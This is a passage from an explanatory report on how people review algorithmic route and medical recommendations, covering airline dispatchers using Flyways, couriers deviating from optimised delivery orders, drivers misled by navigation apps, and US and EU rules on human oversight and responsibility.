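Nobody can verify who wrote these posts, and one poster said that the tool had already improved since the airline began using it the year before. Still, people who apparently knew the same program disagreed about whether it accounted for thunderstorms, and a dispatcher who is wrong about that will check the wrong things. Bret Peyton, who manages Alaska's operations centre, told Rose that it took a while to convince dispatchers that the tool was only an aid, but that they accepted it once they saw results.

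### Why a rejection needs a reason

When a dispatcher rejects a route, the software prompts them for a reason, such as weather that looked bad or a path too close to airspace the aircraft should avoid. Without a reason, a rejection would be hard to learn from, because the dispatcher may have seen a real hazard or may just prefer the usual route. Software that treated both alike would gradually go back to proposing the usual routes.

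For this reason, according to Kwon, the developers filter out some of the answers so that Flyways doesn't merely copy dispatchers' choices. But if the developers mistake a dispatcher's justified worry for a habit, the software will keep proposing the same bad route, and dispatchers will have to catch it each time.

Asking for a reason only after a rejection also makes accepting slightly easier. The few seconds it takes to give a reason hardly matter on a quiet day, but a dispatcher with several flights about to leave may accept a marginal route or click the first plausible reason. The airline could ask for a reason after a small random sample of acceptances too. It would then learn what dispatchers had checked before accepting a route, and rejections would no longer be the only decisions that require extra work.

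### A low acceptance rate

During the six-month trial in 2020, Flyways found a possible saving on 64% of Alaska's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to Alaska Business. If each of those flights had one recommendation, dispatchers changed the route of about one flight in five. In 2021, Saleh told Travel Weekly that dispatchers accepted the recommendations about half the time. Rose's August 2026 report gives newer savings figures but no acceptance rate.

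Rejecting two proposals out of three could reflect careful review or distrust. The rate alone can't show which, because it doesn't separate rejected unsuitable routes from rejected good ones. The same is true of the alerts that the German radiologists rejected.

The apparent rise in acceptance from a third to a half is just as ambiguous. The proposals may have improved, or dispatchers may have learned when to rely on them or become complacent. According to Kahn, Alaska expected acceptance to rise as dispatchers got used to the software, which could happen even if the proposals did not improve.

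A low rate can also mean that nobody looked at the suggestions. NASA researchers tested a similar tool, Dynamic Weather Routes, at American Airlines from July 2012 to November 2013. It searched for shortcuts for aircraft already in the air, and airline staff decided whether each was acceptable. McNally (2013) gives the number of flights that reached each stage and the flying time the new routes could save.

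| | Flights | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool proposed a route** | 6,112 | 38,882 |
| **Staff evaluated it** | 1,361 | 8,145 |
| **Staff accepted it** | 808 | 4,403 |
| **Controllers then changed the route** | 260 | 1,241 |

Staff accepted 59% of the routes they evaluated but only 13% of all those proposed. Most of the difference comes from the 4,751 flights whose proposals they never evaluated, and McNally names staffing as a primary reason. The airline mainly needed more people at the desk, but someone who saw only the 13% might blame the tool or the staff's attitude to it. An acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the airline also reports how many proposals staff evaluated.

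Some evidence suggests that the staff did use the information on their screens. McNally, Sheth and colleagues (2013), in *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines*, found that only 2 of 83 accepted routes would have taken the aircraft through a congested sector within 30 minutes, and concluded that staff considered the congestion data. But the tool already took congestion into account when it searched for routes. If hardly any of its proposals crossed a congested sector, even a careless reviewer would have accepted very few that did.

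### How much the new routes save

An accepted route produces savings only if an aircraft flies it. In the NASA trial, the changes that controllers made after staff had accepted a proposal were worth 28% of the accepted savings. This figure may overstate the tool's effect, because it includes any changes that pilots or controllers would have made without it.

Flyways usually changes the plan before take-off, which may preserve more of its savings. But one poster on the forum complains that many crews still ask for a direct route in the air, thinking it will be quicker. The flight then no longer follows the plan, so comparing planned and actual times is a poor way to judge the software.

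All the published savings from Flyways are Alaska Airlines' own figures. The airline claimed savings of 5.3 minutes per flight and 480,000 gallons of fuel for the 2020 trial, and an average of 2.7 minutes per flight for January to September 2022. In a later post, it said the software had offered improvements for 55% of flights, cut fuel use by 3% to 5% on flights longer than four hours, and saved over 1.2 million gallons in the previous year.

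Alaska burned about 750 million gallons of fuel a year before the pandemic, so the claimed saving of 1.2 million gallons is less than 0.2% of that. If every flight over four hours had used 3% to 5% less fuel, those flights together could have burned at most about 40 million gallons, which seems very little for an airline that flies across the continent. The 3% to 5% probably applies only to flights on which dispatchers accepted a new route. Rose reports a more recent claim of tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons saved a year. Even 20,000 hours would mean 50 gallons for each hour saved, but an airliner burns several hundred gallons an hour, so the two numbers can't be measures of the same thing.

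The savings may well be real. An aviation researcher at the International Council on Clean Transportation told Kwon that Alaska's figures were about what one would expect, though not a huge reduction. But the savings are measured against the route the dispatcher would otherwise have chosen, which the airline has to estimate. A stronger test would be to show dispatchers proposals for a random half of flights and compare the fuel burned by each half.

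### Couriers and the nearest stop

Couriers review planned routes much less formally than flight dispatchers do. A courier who disagrees with the planned order of stops can drive to a different one. The order usually comes from solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the quickest way to visit each stop once. Ten stops can be visited in more than 3.6 million orders, so people can't compare them all and tend to rely on simple rules.

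The simplest rule for choosing a route is to go to the nearest stop next. Suppose a courier has three stops on one straight road, two to the east, 2 and 9 minutes away, and one to the west, 3 minutes away. Going to the nearest stop each time takes 2 + 5 + 12 = 19 minutes. Going west first takes 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 minutes. The faster route starts with a longer drive, so it can feel like a mistake at first.

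Couriers in Shanghai seem to make this choice often. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, used records of about 1.4 million parcels that 1,733 couriers delivered over six months for Cainiao, a large Chinese logistics company. They trained a model to predict how long a trip between two addresses would take at a given hour, including the time to hand over the parcel. They used these predictions to compute the quickest delivery order for 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops. Whenever a courier went to a different stop than the computed one, the researchers recomputed the quickest order from there.

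The courier's next stop matched the computed one 47% of the time. With two parcels left, the match was 65%, compared with 50% by chance. With 14 or more left, it fell below 30%, which is still far better than chance.

To find out what attracted couriers to a stop, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul fitted a choice model in which each available stop j has a score V(j), and

probability of choosing j = exp(V(j)) / Σ exp(V(k)), summed over every stop k still to visit.

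Couriers were about 1.65 times as likely to choose the computed best stop as an otherwise identical one, which corresponds to an extra 0.501 in the stop's score. Distance and predicted time both lower the score, distance much more than time. The computed stop loses its advantage once its distance and predicted time are both about 37% greater than another stop's. Couriers also preferred stops on the outer edge of their remaining area, and they favoured short distances even more in the evening rush hour.

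By the model's predictions, the median route took 54% longer than the computed optimum. The gap was 29% for short routes and 80% for long ones. About 6% of routes were at least as fast as the computed one. Experience made almost no difference to the median, but inexperienced couriers had more of the very slow routes.

The study's main weakness is that Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul computed the optimal order themselves and did not know what navigation tools the couriers had. A courier who never saw the computed order can't have rejected it. The study therefore measures differences between the computed order and the one couriers took, but does not show how couriers respond to advice.

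The 54% also compares two predictions, since nobody drove the computed routes. An optimiser tends to choose trips whose times the model has underestimated, because those look the fastest, so the computed route would probably take longer than predicted. The median route couriers drove took 51% longer than the model had predicted for it. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul infer that the couriers had no better information about traffic than the model did. That may be right, but a courier could still know when a customer will be at home, which the computed order doesn't take into account.

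Radiologists do something similar with their worklists. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a 2018 study by Ibanez and colleagues in which radiologists departed from the prescribed order of cases, doing quick cases first and grouping similar ones together. This made them less productive overall, although the more experienced doctors deviated more and were also more productive. People in both jobs seem to like finishing something quickly for its own sake.

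### What couriers know that planners don't

In *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Li and Phillips (2018) compared the planned and actual order of stops on 55,525 of a soft drinks company's routes over a year in Mexico and the United States. Crews departed from the planned order on 75% of routes overall (46% in Mexico and 80% in the United States).

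Later papers sometimes cite this result as three out of four deliveries, which makes the crews look more independent than they were, because a whole route counts as a deviation even if the crew swaps only one pair of stops. On the routes that deviated, about 55% of the segments between stops differed from the plan.

Li and Phillips concluded that drivers do not know better than planners, although the result is sometimes presented as a sign that they do. When crews changed the order of stops, their routes were 2.6% longer on average, measured in straight lines between stops, and the changes added no economic value. Crews deviated more often, and added proportionally more distance, on routes with more customers. This agrees with the Shanghai result that people stray further from the optimum when they have more stops to put in order.

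To judge whether the deviations were worthwhile, the company would have to count waiting time and failed deliveries as well as distance. In the United States, the deviations added only 1.7% to the distance, and a crew could easily make up for that by arriving when a shop was ready to receive the drinks. In Mexico they added 12.1%, which is harder to explain this way.

Couriers can have useful knowledge. DHL researchers, in 2023 work described by Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, give the examples of avoiding streets near schools in the morning and visiting offices when somebody is there to sign. In a study by Mao and colleagues, drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. This evidence shows that good drivers know things worth learning, but not that drivers are typically using that knowledge when they deviate from a planned route.

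Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, propose a way to separate drivers' knowledge from their preferences. They assume that many drivers share the same knowledge of an area but differ in their personal preferences, so a pattern that appears in many drivers' routes should mostly reflect knowledge. The Shanghai study is a problem for this assumption, because a preference for the nearest stop was common among couriers there and seems to have made their routes slower.

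### When a changed stop order pays

Suppose the plan sends a courier to a small shop at 9:40, and the courier suspects that it opens at 10. Visiting it later adds 6 minutes of driving. If the courier keeps to the plan and finds the shop closed, the failed delivery costs 20 minutes for a second trip. With p as the chance of failure at 9:40, and assuming that the later visit is certain to succeed, the change pays only if

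20p > 6, or p > 30%.

If the shop is closed on eight mornings out of ten, the change saves an average of 16 minutes and adds 6, for a net saving of 10. If it is closed on one morning in ten, the change saves an average of 2 minutes and still adds 6, for a net loss of 4. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of parcels need another delivery, whatever the reason. At that average rate the change would lose time, so the courier needs a specific reason to think that this stop is much riskier than most.

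If the later visit could also fail, only the reduction in risk counts. Moving the stop from a time with a 50% chance of failure to one with a 30% chance saves 4 minutes on average, which is less than the 6 minutes it adds.

A study that compared only driving times would record the changed order as 6 minutes worse, even when it was clearly the right decision. The courier's own incentives may also distort the choice. If a colleague would make the second trip the next day, changing the order adds 6 minutes to the courier's route but saves the colleague 20, so a courier in a hurry may follow a plan that he or she expects to fail.

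The courier's estimate of p may also be based on only a few visits. Two failures in four visits suggest a 50% chance, but a shop that is usually open could easily have been closed on two of those mornings by chance. The company may have records of 60 visits by a dozen couriers, which would give a much better estimate than one courier's memory.

### Learning from deviations

If the records confirm that the shop is closed before 10, the planner should add its opening hours. These hours are a time window in the travelling salesman problem, so any route that reaches the shop too early is invalid or carries a penalty. The courier no longer has to catch the same mistake every morning, and new couriers benefit too.

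Where the reason is less obvious, a planner can look for patterns in the routes drivers took. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe a method DHL uses to identify which moves from one stop to another are feasible. Amazon released route data for a research competition on learning from effective drivers. Cook and colleagues, who entered the competition, extracted constraints from the data and added them to the usual optimisation. A constraint learned this way may still reflect only drivers' habits. Before making it permanent, a company could have some couriers try the computed order and compare the total time, including failed deliveries.

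Dieter and colleagues don't try to identify each constraint. They use machine learning to predict the order r that a driver would take, then look for the cheapest order s that stays close enough to it:

minimise C(s), subject to D(s, r) ≤ δ.

C(s) is the cost of the order, including penalties for late arrivals. D measures how much two orders differ, for instance by the length of the longest sequence of stops that appears in both. The planner chooses the limit δ. If δ is zero, the software proposes the order the driver would have chosen, and if δ is very large, the driver's habits don't affect the proposal. Dieter and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's data and expect drivers to accept routes closer to their habits more often, but acknowledge that this is still speculation.

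A slightly worse route can save more time overall if more people follow it. If couriers follow 30% of proposals that each save 10 minutes, the average saving is 3 minutes per proposal, but if they follow 80% of more familiar routes that each save 6 minutes, the average is 4.8 minutes. *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes*, by NASA researchers Evans, Sridhar and McNally, applies the same idea to aircraft, analysing commonly used routings to make the tool's shortcuts more acceptable. Software that favours familiar routes risks proposing only what people already do. Flyways' developers try to avoid this by filtering dispatchers' answers.

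Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest that planners penalise long stretches between stops, since couriers tend to refuse them. They also suggest showing couriers only two or three possible next stops and hiding the rest, which would leave couriers some control while preventing very bad choices. They haven't tested this. Limiting the choice would probably bring couriers closer to the computed order, but couriers who can't see the later stops can't notice that they will reach a shop after it closes.

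## How drivers check navigation directions on the road

Before leaving, a driver can view a navigation app's whole route, zoom in on an unfamiliar road, compare alternatives or check another source for closures. Once the car is moving, the driver has only seconds to judge each instruction and each offer of a new route. Errors are much easier to find before departure, but a check made then can't cover anything that changes during the drive.

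### When doing nothing counts as yes

A navigation app needs a default for when the driver doesn't respond. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) reports that Waze begins giving directions immediately at the start of a trip and leaves the driver to look for alternatives. A driver who does nothing therefore accepts the first route. Later in the trip, Waze offers "Change route" and "No thanks" buttons, but it is unclear what happens if the driver taps neither. Android Central's complaint about automatic rerouting suggests that Google Maps sometimes changes the route when the driver doesn't respond.

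Whether an app should switch routes when the driver doesn't respond depends on how often the new routes are wrong. Suppose a good reroute saves 5 minutes, a bad one adds 30, and the driver is too busy to answer any of the offers. If 10 of 100 offers are bad, accepting them all saves 450 minutes and adds 300. If 20 are bad, it saves 400 and adds 600. The driver breaks even when about 14% are bad. An app could also vary the default by switching between two main roads without a response, but requiring the driver to tap the screen before the route turns onto a single-track or unpaved road.

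Google Maps asks other users to confirm a reported crash or obstacle. If nobody does, the report is supposed to expire, on the assumption that the hazard has gone. But McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, describes a fault that left reports on the map for hours or even days, apparently in particular areas such as Chicago. A driver there might have avoided a marked crash that had already been cleared.

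Drivers also can't easily tell whether the recommended route is the fastest. In *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) reports that the app sent some drivers on slower routes during a ten-city test and that congestion eased. If so, those drivers could hardly have noticed, because they couldn't see how long the other route would have taken.

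### What fits into a two-second glance

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2013 guidelines on driver distraction recommend that no task on a car's built-in screen require a glance longer than two seconds, or more than 12 seconds of glances in total. The guidelines are voluntary limits for designers and do not guarantee that a two-second glance is safe. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 54 metres in two seconds. Two seconds is long enough to read a street name or the number of minutes saved, but not to find out why the app shows a road as closed.

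Checking the screen can itself cause a crash. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) studied 158 serious incidents linked to navigation devices in *Understanding "Death by GPS"* and found that 21 of the deadly ones involved distraction. In five cases, drivers were using features they didn't need at the time. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, something a careful driver might also do to check an unfamiliar road.

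In the break-even test for review, the harm that review prevents, edrH, had to exceed the harm from wrongly rejecting correct recommendations, (1 − e)fK. Looking at a screen while driving adds an expected harm of its own, L, so checking is worthwhile only if

edrH > (1 − e)fK + L.

Each time drivers check a direction on the screen, they risk a crash by looking away from the road, whether or not the direction is wrong. If one direction in 1,000 is wrong and drivers catch half of the errors by looking at the screen, it takes 2,000 looks on average to prevent one wrong turn. That isn't worth the risk if most wrong turns cause only a few minutes' delay. In a parked car, looking at the screen doesn't carry this risk, so the same check can be well worth making.

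Drivers should be watching the road anyway, so checking directions against it doesn't add the risk that looking at a screen does. While driving, they therefore have to rely mainly on signs, the road surface and the traffic ahead. A passenger can check the screen.

### Why drivers follow or ignore directions

Samson and Sumi recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan. Cameras filmed the road and the inside of the car, and drivers recorded their phone screens. The researchers then showed each driver clips of the places where they had left the recommended route and asked why.

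Drivers set out on a recommended route on 37 trips and on their regular route on 28. They most often chose a route because it was familiar. They chose only about 8 of the 37 recommended routes because of a fast arrival time. One driver said he would try a new route if it saved at least 10 minutes, but not if it saved two to five. This rule is sensible if the predicted saving is uncertain and an unfamiliar road can bring surprises.

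The drivers deviated from the recommended routes 153 times, often for more than one reason. In 34% of cases, they reacted to something they saw on the road. One refused a turn because the traffic there looked as bad as the traffic he was in. Another ignored a loop through residential streets because the main road was already moving freely. In 27% of cases, the recommended road seemed unsuitable, for example because it was narrow, badly lit or full of pedestrians. Samson and Sumi put 94% of the deviations under "practicality and sensibility", a category too broad to explain much.

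These drivers had evidence the app lacked, but they may not usually have improved the route. The 53 trips with deviations took 3.1 minutes longer on average than the estimate for the recommended route. The times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance, and nobody drove the recommended routes to test the estimates. Trips with more than five deviations took 14.6 minutes longer, but there were only eight of them, and drivers have more reasons to deviate when a trip runs into trouble.

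Drivers followed navigation directions most closely in the places they knew least. Most followed the app or in-car system throughout when driving to completely new destinations. A few deliberately ignored it on familiar trips, one because she did not want to become dependent on it.

A driver in Japan was visibly surprised when her in-car system directed her to turn away from her destination, but she made the turn even though she had noticed the error. As she turned, she asked a passenger to find the next turn, and the passenger switched to Waze. A driver who recognises that a direction is probably wrong may still not know what to do instead, and at a junction the easiest action is often to follow the direction just announced.

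The study does not report what share of wrong directions drivers caught, because the researchers didn't plant any and often couldn't know whether the rejected route was worse. To measure this, they would have needed to give drivers deliberately wrong directions in a simulator or on a closed road, similar to the trials that gave doctors deliberate errors.

### What went wrong in 158 serious incidents

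Lin and colleagues studied incidents in which drivers missed an error, misunderstood the device, or were distracted by it. No authority records such incidents, so they searched a news database for English-language articles published since 2010. They found 408 relevant articles, removed opinion columns, and kept one article for each incident. Two researchers with training in geography and computer science then classified what had happened and why.

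| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash involving one vehicle** | 51 | 32% |
| **Crash with another vehicle** | 26 | 17% |
| **Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist** | 13 | 8% |
| **Vehicle stranded or stuck** | 31 | 20% |
| **Long detour** | 25 | 16% |
| **Driving on the wrong side** | 7 | 4% |
| **Trespass** | 5 | 3% |

The incidents killed 52 people. More than half of the crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 15% in a US sample of police-reported crashes. Many drivers hit walls, buildings or guardrails on narrow roads, or drove under bridges that were too low for their vehicles.

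These crashes are consistent with gaps in the route planners' data. Missing or incorrect facts about a road contributed to 64 of the 120 incidents for which the researchers could identify a technological cause. The road was usually on the map, but its width, surface or clearance height was missing or wrong. According to the paper's summary, missing road characteristics contributed to "over 24%" of the incidents. The detailed count is 30, which is 25% of the 120 incidents with an identified technological cause but only 19% of all 158.

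Another 18 incidents involved unclear instructions. In one, a woman driving at night followed an instruction to take the first left at a roundabout. The first left was a motorway exit ramp, and she died after entering the motorway against the traffic. The instruction presumably referred to the first turn she could legally take.

The map can even hide a driver's mistake after it happens. Satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, so navigation software moves the vehicle's symbol to the nearest road, a technique called map matching. Lin and colleagues think this probably contributed to three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks beside a road. The screen would have shown them on the road, falsely reassuring a driver who checked it in the dark.

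The researchers couldn't tell where 37% of the drivers came from. Visitors to the area accounted for 78% of the remaining incidents. One woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". People use navigation more when they are away from home, so the 78% figure doesn't show that visitors are more likely than locals to have an accident on a given trip with the device.

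News reports have other limits as evidence. Journalists may be more likely to cover deaths, which would exaggerate the share of fatal incidents. But the collection would miss a fatal incident if the driver died alone and nobody knew what the device had displayed. A driver who noticed a bad direction and ignored it wouldn't make the news, so the study can show how errors get past drivers but not how often drivers catch them.

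Dirt roads were associated with strandings, especially in bad weather. A British family took what they thought was a significant shortcut and spent four days stuck on an outback road that heavy rain had turned to mud. Similar errors have continued. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) describes how Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas in November 2023 a shortcut along a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but in summer 2026 an Arizona sheriff warned people about the app again.

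### Harm to people who live on the route

Johannes Schöning, who worked on the 2017 study, later led a University of St. Gallen project on a different kind of harm. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article by the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes how Eve Schade, Gian-Luca Savino and Schöning's team collected 90 incidents from 2010 to 2023, again from English-language news. Half of the traffic disruptions were jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles driving through, often on roads not built for them. The two collections cover different problems, so the smaller number doesn't mean that navigation has become safer.

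A driver's review does little to prevent these harms. A shortcut through a village may be quick and safe for a lorry driver, who then has no reason to reject it, but the residents suffer the noise, danger and delay. Schade suggests that apps could tell drivers about such effects and let them choose, for example, between driving through a quiet residential area and spending ten more minutes in traffic.

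Some drivers would probably choose to stay in the traffic, but each would have to give up time for people they will never meet. Closing one street to through traffic can be more reliable, though Savino objects that it may just move the cars to the next neighbourhood. The route planner could instead include the harm to residents in the weight it gives each road segment, so the result wouldn't depend on every driver's goodwill.

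### The A9: a closure that wasn't real

In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road through the Scottish Highlands, as closed between Dunkeld and Pitlochry. The app sent drivers onto the U163, a minor road through the village of Tulliemet, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Maps chiude la A9 per errore*. The U163 has a single lane and no passing places. Cars, campervans and lorries came from both directions, and when two vehicles met, one had to reverse.

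*Navigacija jih je zavedla* ("Navigation misled them"), a report by the Slovenian site 24ur, describes a resident who needed 45 minutes for a journey of just under five kilometres that usually took her ten. Her parents, who live beside the road, didn't feel safe leaving home even for a walk. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three villages could not get out. People also worried that an ambulance or fire engine could not get through.

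The day after the problem began, the government agency Transport Scotland posted on X that the A9 was open and warned drivers about the alternative route. Google removed the false closure from Maps and blamed a temporary technical problem, but did not explain where it came from. Users were still reporting traffic problems days after Google said it had fixed the error, according to *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026).

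A driver approaching the exit could see little that would confirm or rule out the closure. The A9 ahead looked open, but it would also have looked open if the closure were several miles further on. The lack of signs suggested that there was no closure, but didn't prove it.

Suppose 90 of 100 closures shown on the map are real, and 80% of the real ones have a warning sign before the last useful exit. A driver would see no sign for 18 of the real closures and all 10 false ones. A closure without a sign would still be real in 18 of 28 cases, or about 64%, so taking the exit could be reasonable. If 98% of real closures had signs, fewer than 2 would lack one, and a closure without a sign would probably be false.

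The reason for the closure matters because a crash can close a road before anyone puts up a sign, while planned work usually comes with more notice. Traffic Scotland, the public traffic information service, published such a notice for a smaller road beside the same stretch of the A9. It lists the locations of the warning signs, the diversion for cyclists and the expected reopening in summer 2027. A closure symbol on a phone gives the driver much less to check. If the app also stated the cause and the source, a driver who read "planned roadworks" and saw no signs would have good reason to doubt the closure.

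The other cars on the U163 were weak evidence that the route was right, because the app had sent many of them there too. The same was true near Denver airport.

Google could have caught this error more easily than the drivers could. Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u* says that Maps uses anonymous data from users' phones and information from partners such as public agencies. If some drivers stayed on the A9, data from their phones should have shown traffic moving along a road that the map marked as closed. Software could flag that conflict for a person to check before rerouting thousands of drivers.

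A map error can return after it has been reported and corrected. During earlier roadworks, Google Maps showed another part of the A9, between Perth and Luncarty, as closed when it was open. The local council and residents complained repeatedly, and a councillor told The Courier that the map would show the road as open, then as closed again within a couple of days. An automatic data feed may have kept overwriting the correction, but Google didn't confirm the cause.

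### Hickory: a bridge that had collapsed

The opposite error, a route over a road that no longer exists, can be far more dangerous. Philip Paxson died on 30 September 2022 when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, and fell about 20 feet towards a creek.

According to his family's lawsuit, he was driving home at night from his daughter's birthday party, through a neighbourhood he didn't know, and Google Maps directed him over the bridge. It had collapsed nine years earlier and nobody had repaired it. The Associated Press reported when the family sued in September 2023 that state troopers had found no barriers or warning signs.

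The lawsuit alleges that several people had told Google about the bridge. In September 2020, a Hickory resident used the map's "suggest an edit" feature to report that it was directing drivers over the bridge. Google emailed her in November 2020 to say it had received her report and was reviewing the change, but the family claims it took no further action. The family also sued companies it considers responsible for the bridge and the land beside it. Google offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. These are one side's allegations, and legal fault is a separate question from what Paxson could have checked.

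If the account is right, the driver could have checked very little. The app showed a road, there was no barrier, and in the dark he may not have been able to see the gap until it was too late to stop. He was free to reject the route but had no useful evidence for doing so. The resident had that evidence two years earlier, and according to the family her report reached Google, but it did not reach the driver.

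The two cases also show why a driver can't treat missing closure signs as proof that a road is open. The lack of signs suggested that both the A9 and the road in Hickory were open, but only the A9 was.

### A procedure for drivers

Most of the useful checking can be done before the car moves, so the procedure starts there.

1. **Look at the whole route while parked.** Zoom in wherever it leaves a main road, and find out whether the smaller road is paved, wide enough and high enough for the vehicle. Drivers of large vehicles need a route planned for their size. Google itself warns that its navigation is not meant for them, according to Kurir.

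2. **Check the weather and official closures.** After heavy rain or snow, choose the paved main road even if a dirt road looks faster. If the app shows a main road as closed, look at the road authority's website for a cause and a diversion.

3. **Decide in advance what a shortcut must save.** A driver might accept any reroute between main roads, but take an unfamiliar minor road only if it saves at least 15 minutes. This leaves one less thing to work out at the exit.

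4. **Put people and signs above the app.** Follow police officers and road workers first, then barriers, "road closed" and "no entry" signs, and height or weight limits. WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’* describes an ambulance in Wingate, North Carolina, that repeatedly hit a dead end after its navigation sent it up a private road. A sign at the entrance read "Dead End Private Road".

5. **Use the official diversion when a road really is closed.** Scottish police agree such routes with the authorities in advance, but they can be slow. After one A9 closure, drivers told The Press and Journal that they had needed more than four hours to cover 24 miles. Waiting or postponing the trip may be better than looking for a shortcut.

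6. **Miss the turn if an instruction seems wrong.** Stay on the road as long as it is safe and legal, and let the app recalculate. If it keeps suggesting the same turn, park before looking at the map or typing anything.

7. **Drive slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see.** Suppose the headlights show 50 metres of road. With 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking on a dry surface, a car stops in about 33 metres from 30 miles an hour, but needs about 69 metres from 50. A wet or loose surface makes both distances longer.

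8. **Turn back while there is still room.** Stop and replan at the first safe place if the paving ends, water covers the road or the lane becomes too narrow for two vehicles. Don't continue just because other cars are doing so. Turning round at the start of a dirt road may cost ten minutes, while another mile could leave the car stuck with no space to turn.

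## Who is responsible for the final decision

Doctors, dispatchers and drivers can refuse an AI recommendation, and the law generally holds them responsible for what they do with it. New rules on medical AI mostly bind the companies that make the tools and the hospitals that use them. A doctor's personal liability still comes mainly from malpractice law, and a driver's from the ordinary duty to drive carefully.

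### US medicine: advice the doctor can check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that doctors can check the reasons for its advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of this exemption. It is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The FDA lists this guidance as final, but it isn't legally binding.

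Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

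For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show any missing or unexpected patient data.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the FDA's criterion that professionals be able to review the basis for its advice, because they are unlikely to have time. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it as a device.

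Mammography and X-ray tools fail the first criterion, so they are devices too. A language model that reads only a doctor's notes could qualify for the exemption if it met all four criteria. The FDA would then not review the model as a device before doctors received its advice, so the doctor's own check would be more important.

The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends and provides, not how well doctors use the tool. In the dermatology trial, doctors could check the sources CORA cited, but they often thought a source supported a wrong answer. A developer could therefore meet the criterion with a tool whose errors doctors often miss.

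### Europe: the power to disregard the output

The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

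Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong advice in the Pakistan trial lowered the scores even of doctors trained to question AI output.

Organisations that use these systems have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article lists time, which is one of the four conditions for meaningful oversight. "Support" could reasonably include time, but a hospital that gave its radiologists ten seconds for each alert might argue that it doesn't.

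These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

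Simple medical devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside the high-risk category, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The agreed amendment also lets the Commission waive some requirements where medical device law already imposes the same ones. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool now can still put Article 14's requirements in the contract.

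### Two signatures for a flight, none for a detour

Airline dispatchers have a more clearly defined duty than doctors who review AI. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses dispatchers, and they share legal responsibility for an aircraft's safety with its pilots, as Kahn reports. Under US aviation rules, the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning a flight before departure and releasing it, and each may sign the release only if they believe the flight can be made safely. These rules still apply when dispatchers use Flyways. Kahn writes that the dispatcher still has a legal duty to make the final call on the flight plan, but the captain can refuse to fly it.

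Requiring a second signature reduces errors only if the second person can find mistakes the first one missed. If a dispatcher catches half the unsafe routes and a captain independently catches half of the rest, a quarter get through. If both rely on the same mistaken storm forecast, close to half could get through.

Drivers make the final decision alone. They owe other road users the care a reasonable driver would take in the same conditions, and an instruction from an app does not lower that standard. A driver who follows an app past a "no entry" sign and hits a cyclist can't expect the app's mistake to excuse the collision.

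Google warns in its terms for Maps that actual conditions may differ from the map, and tells users to exercise their own judgement and use the service at their own risk. This is a reasonable description of the driver's job when the driver can see a flooded road, but much less reasonable when the driver can't see the error, as the Paxson family alleges in its lawsuit. The terms are also an agreement between Google and the user, and a cyclist or a resident on the route never agreed to them.

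### Why overriding costs the doctor more

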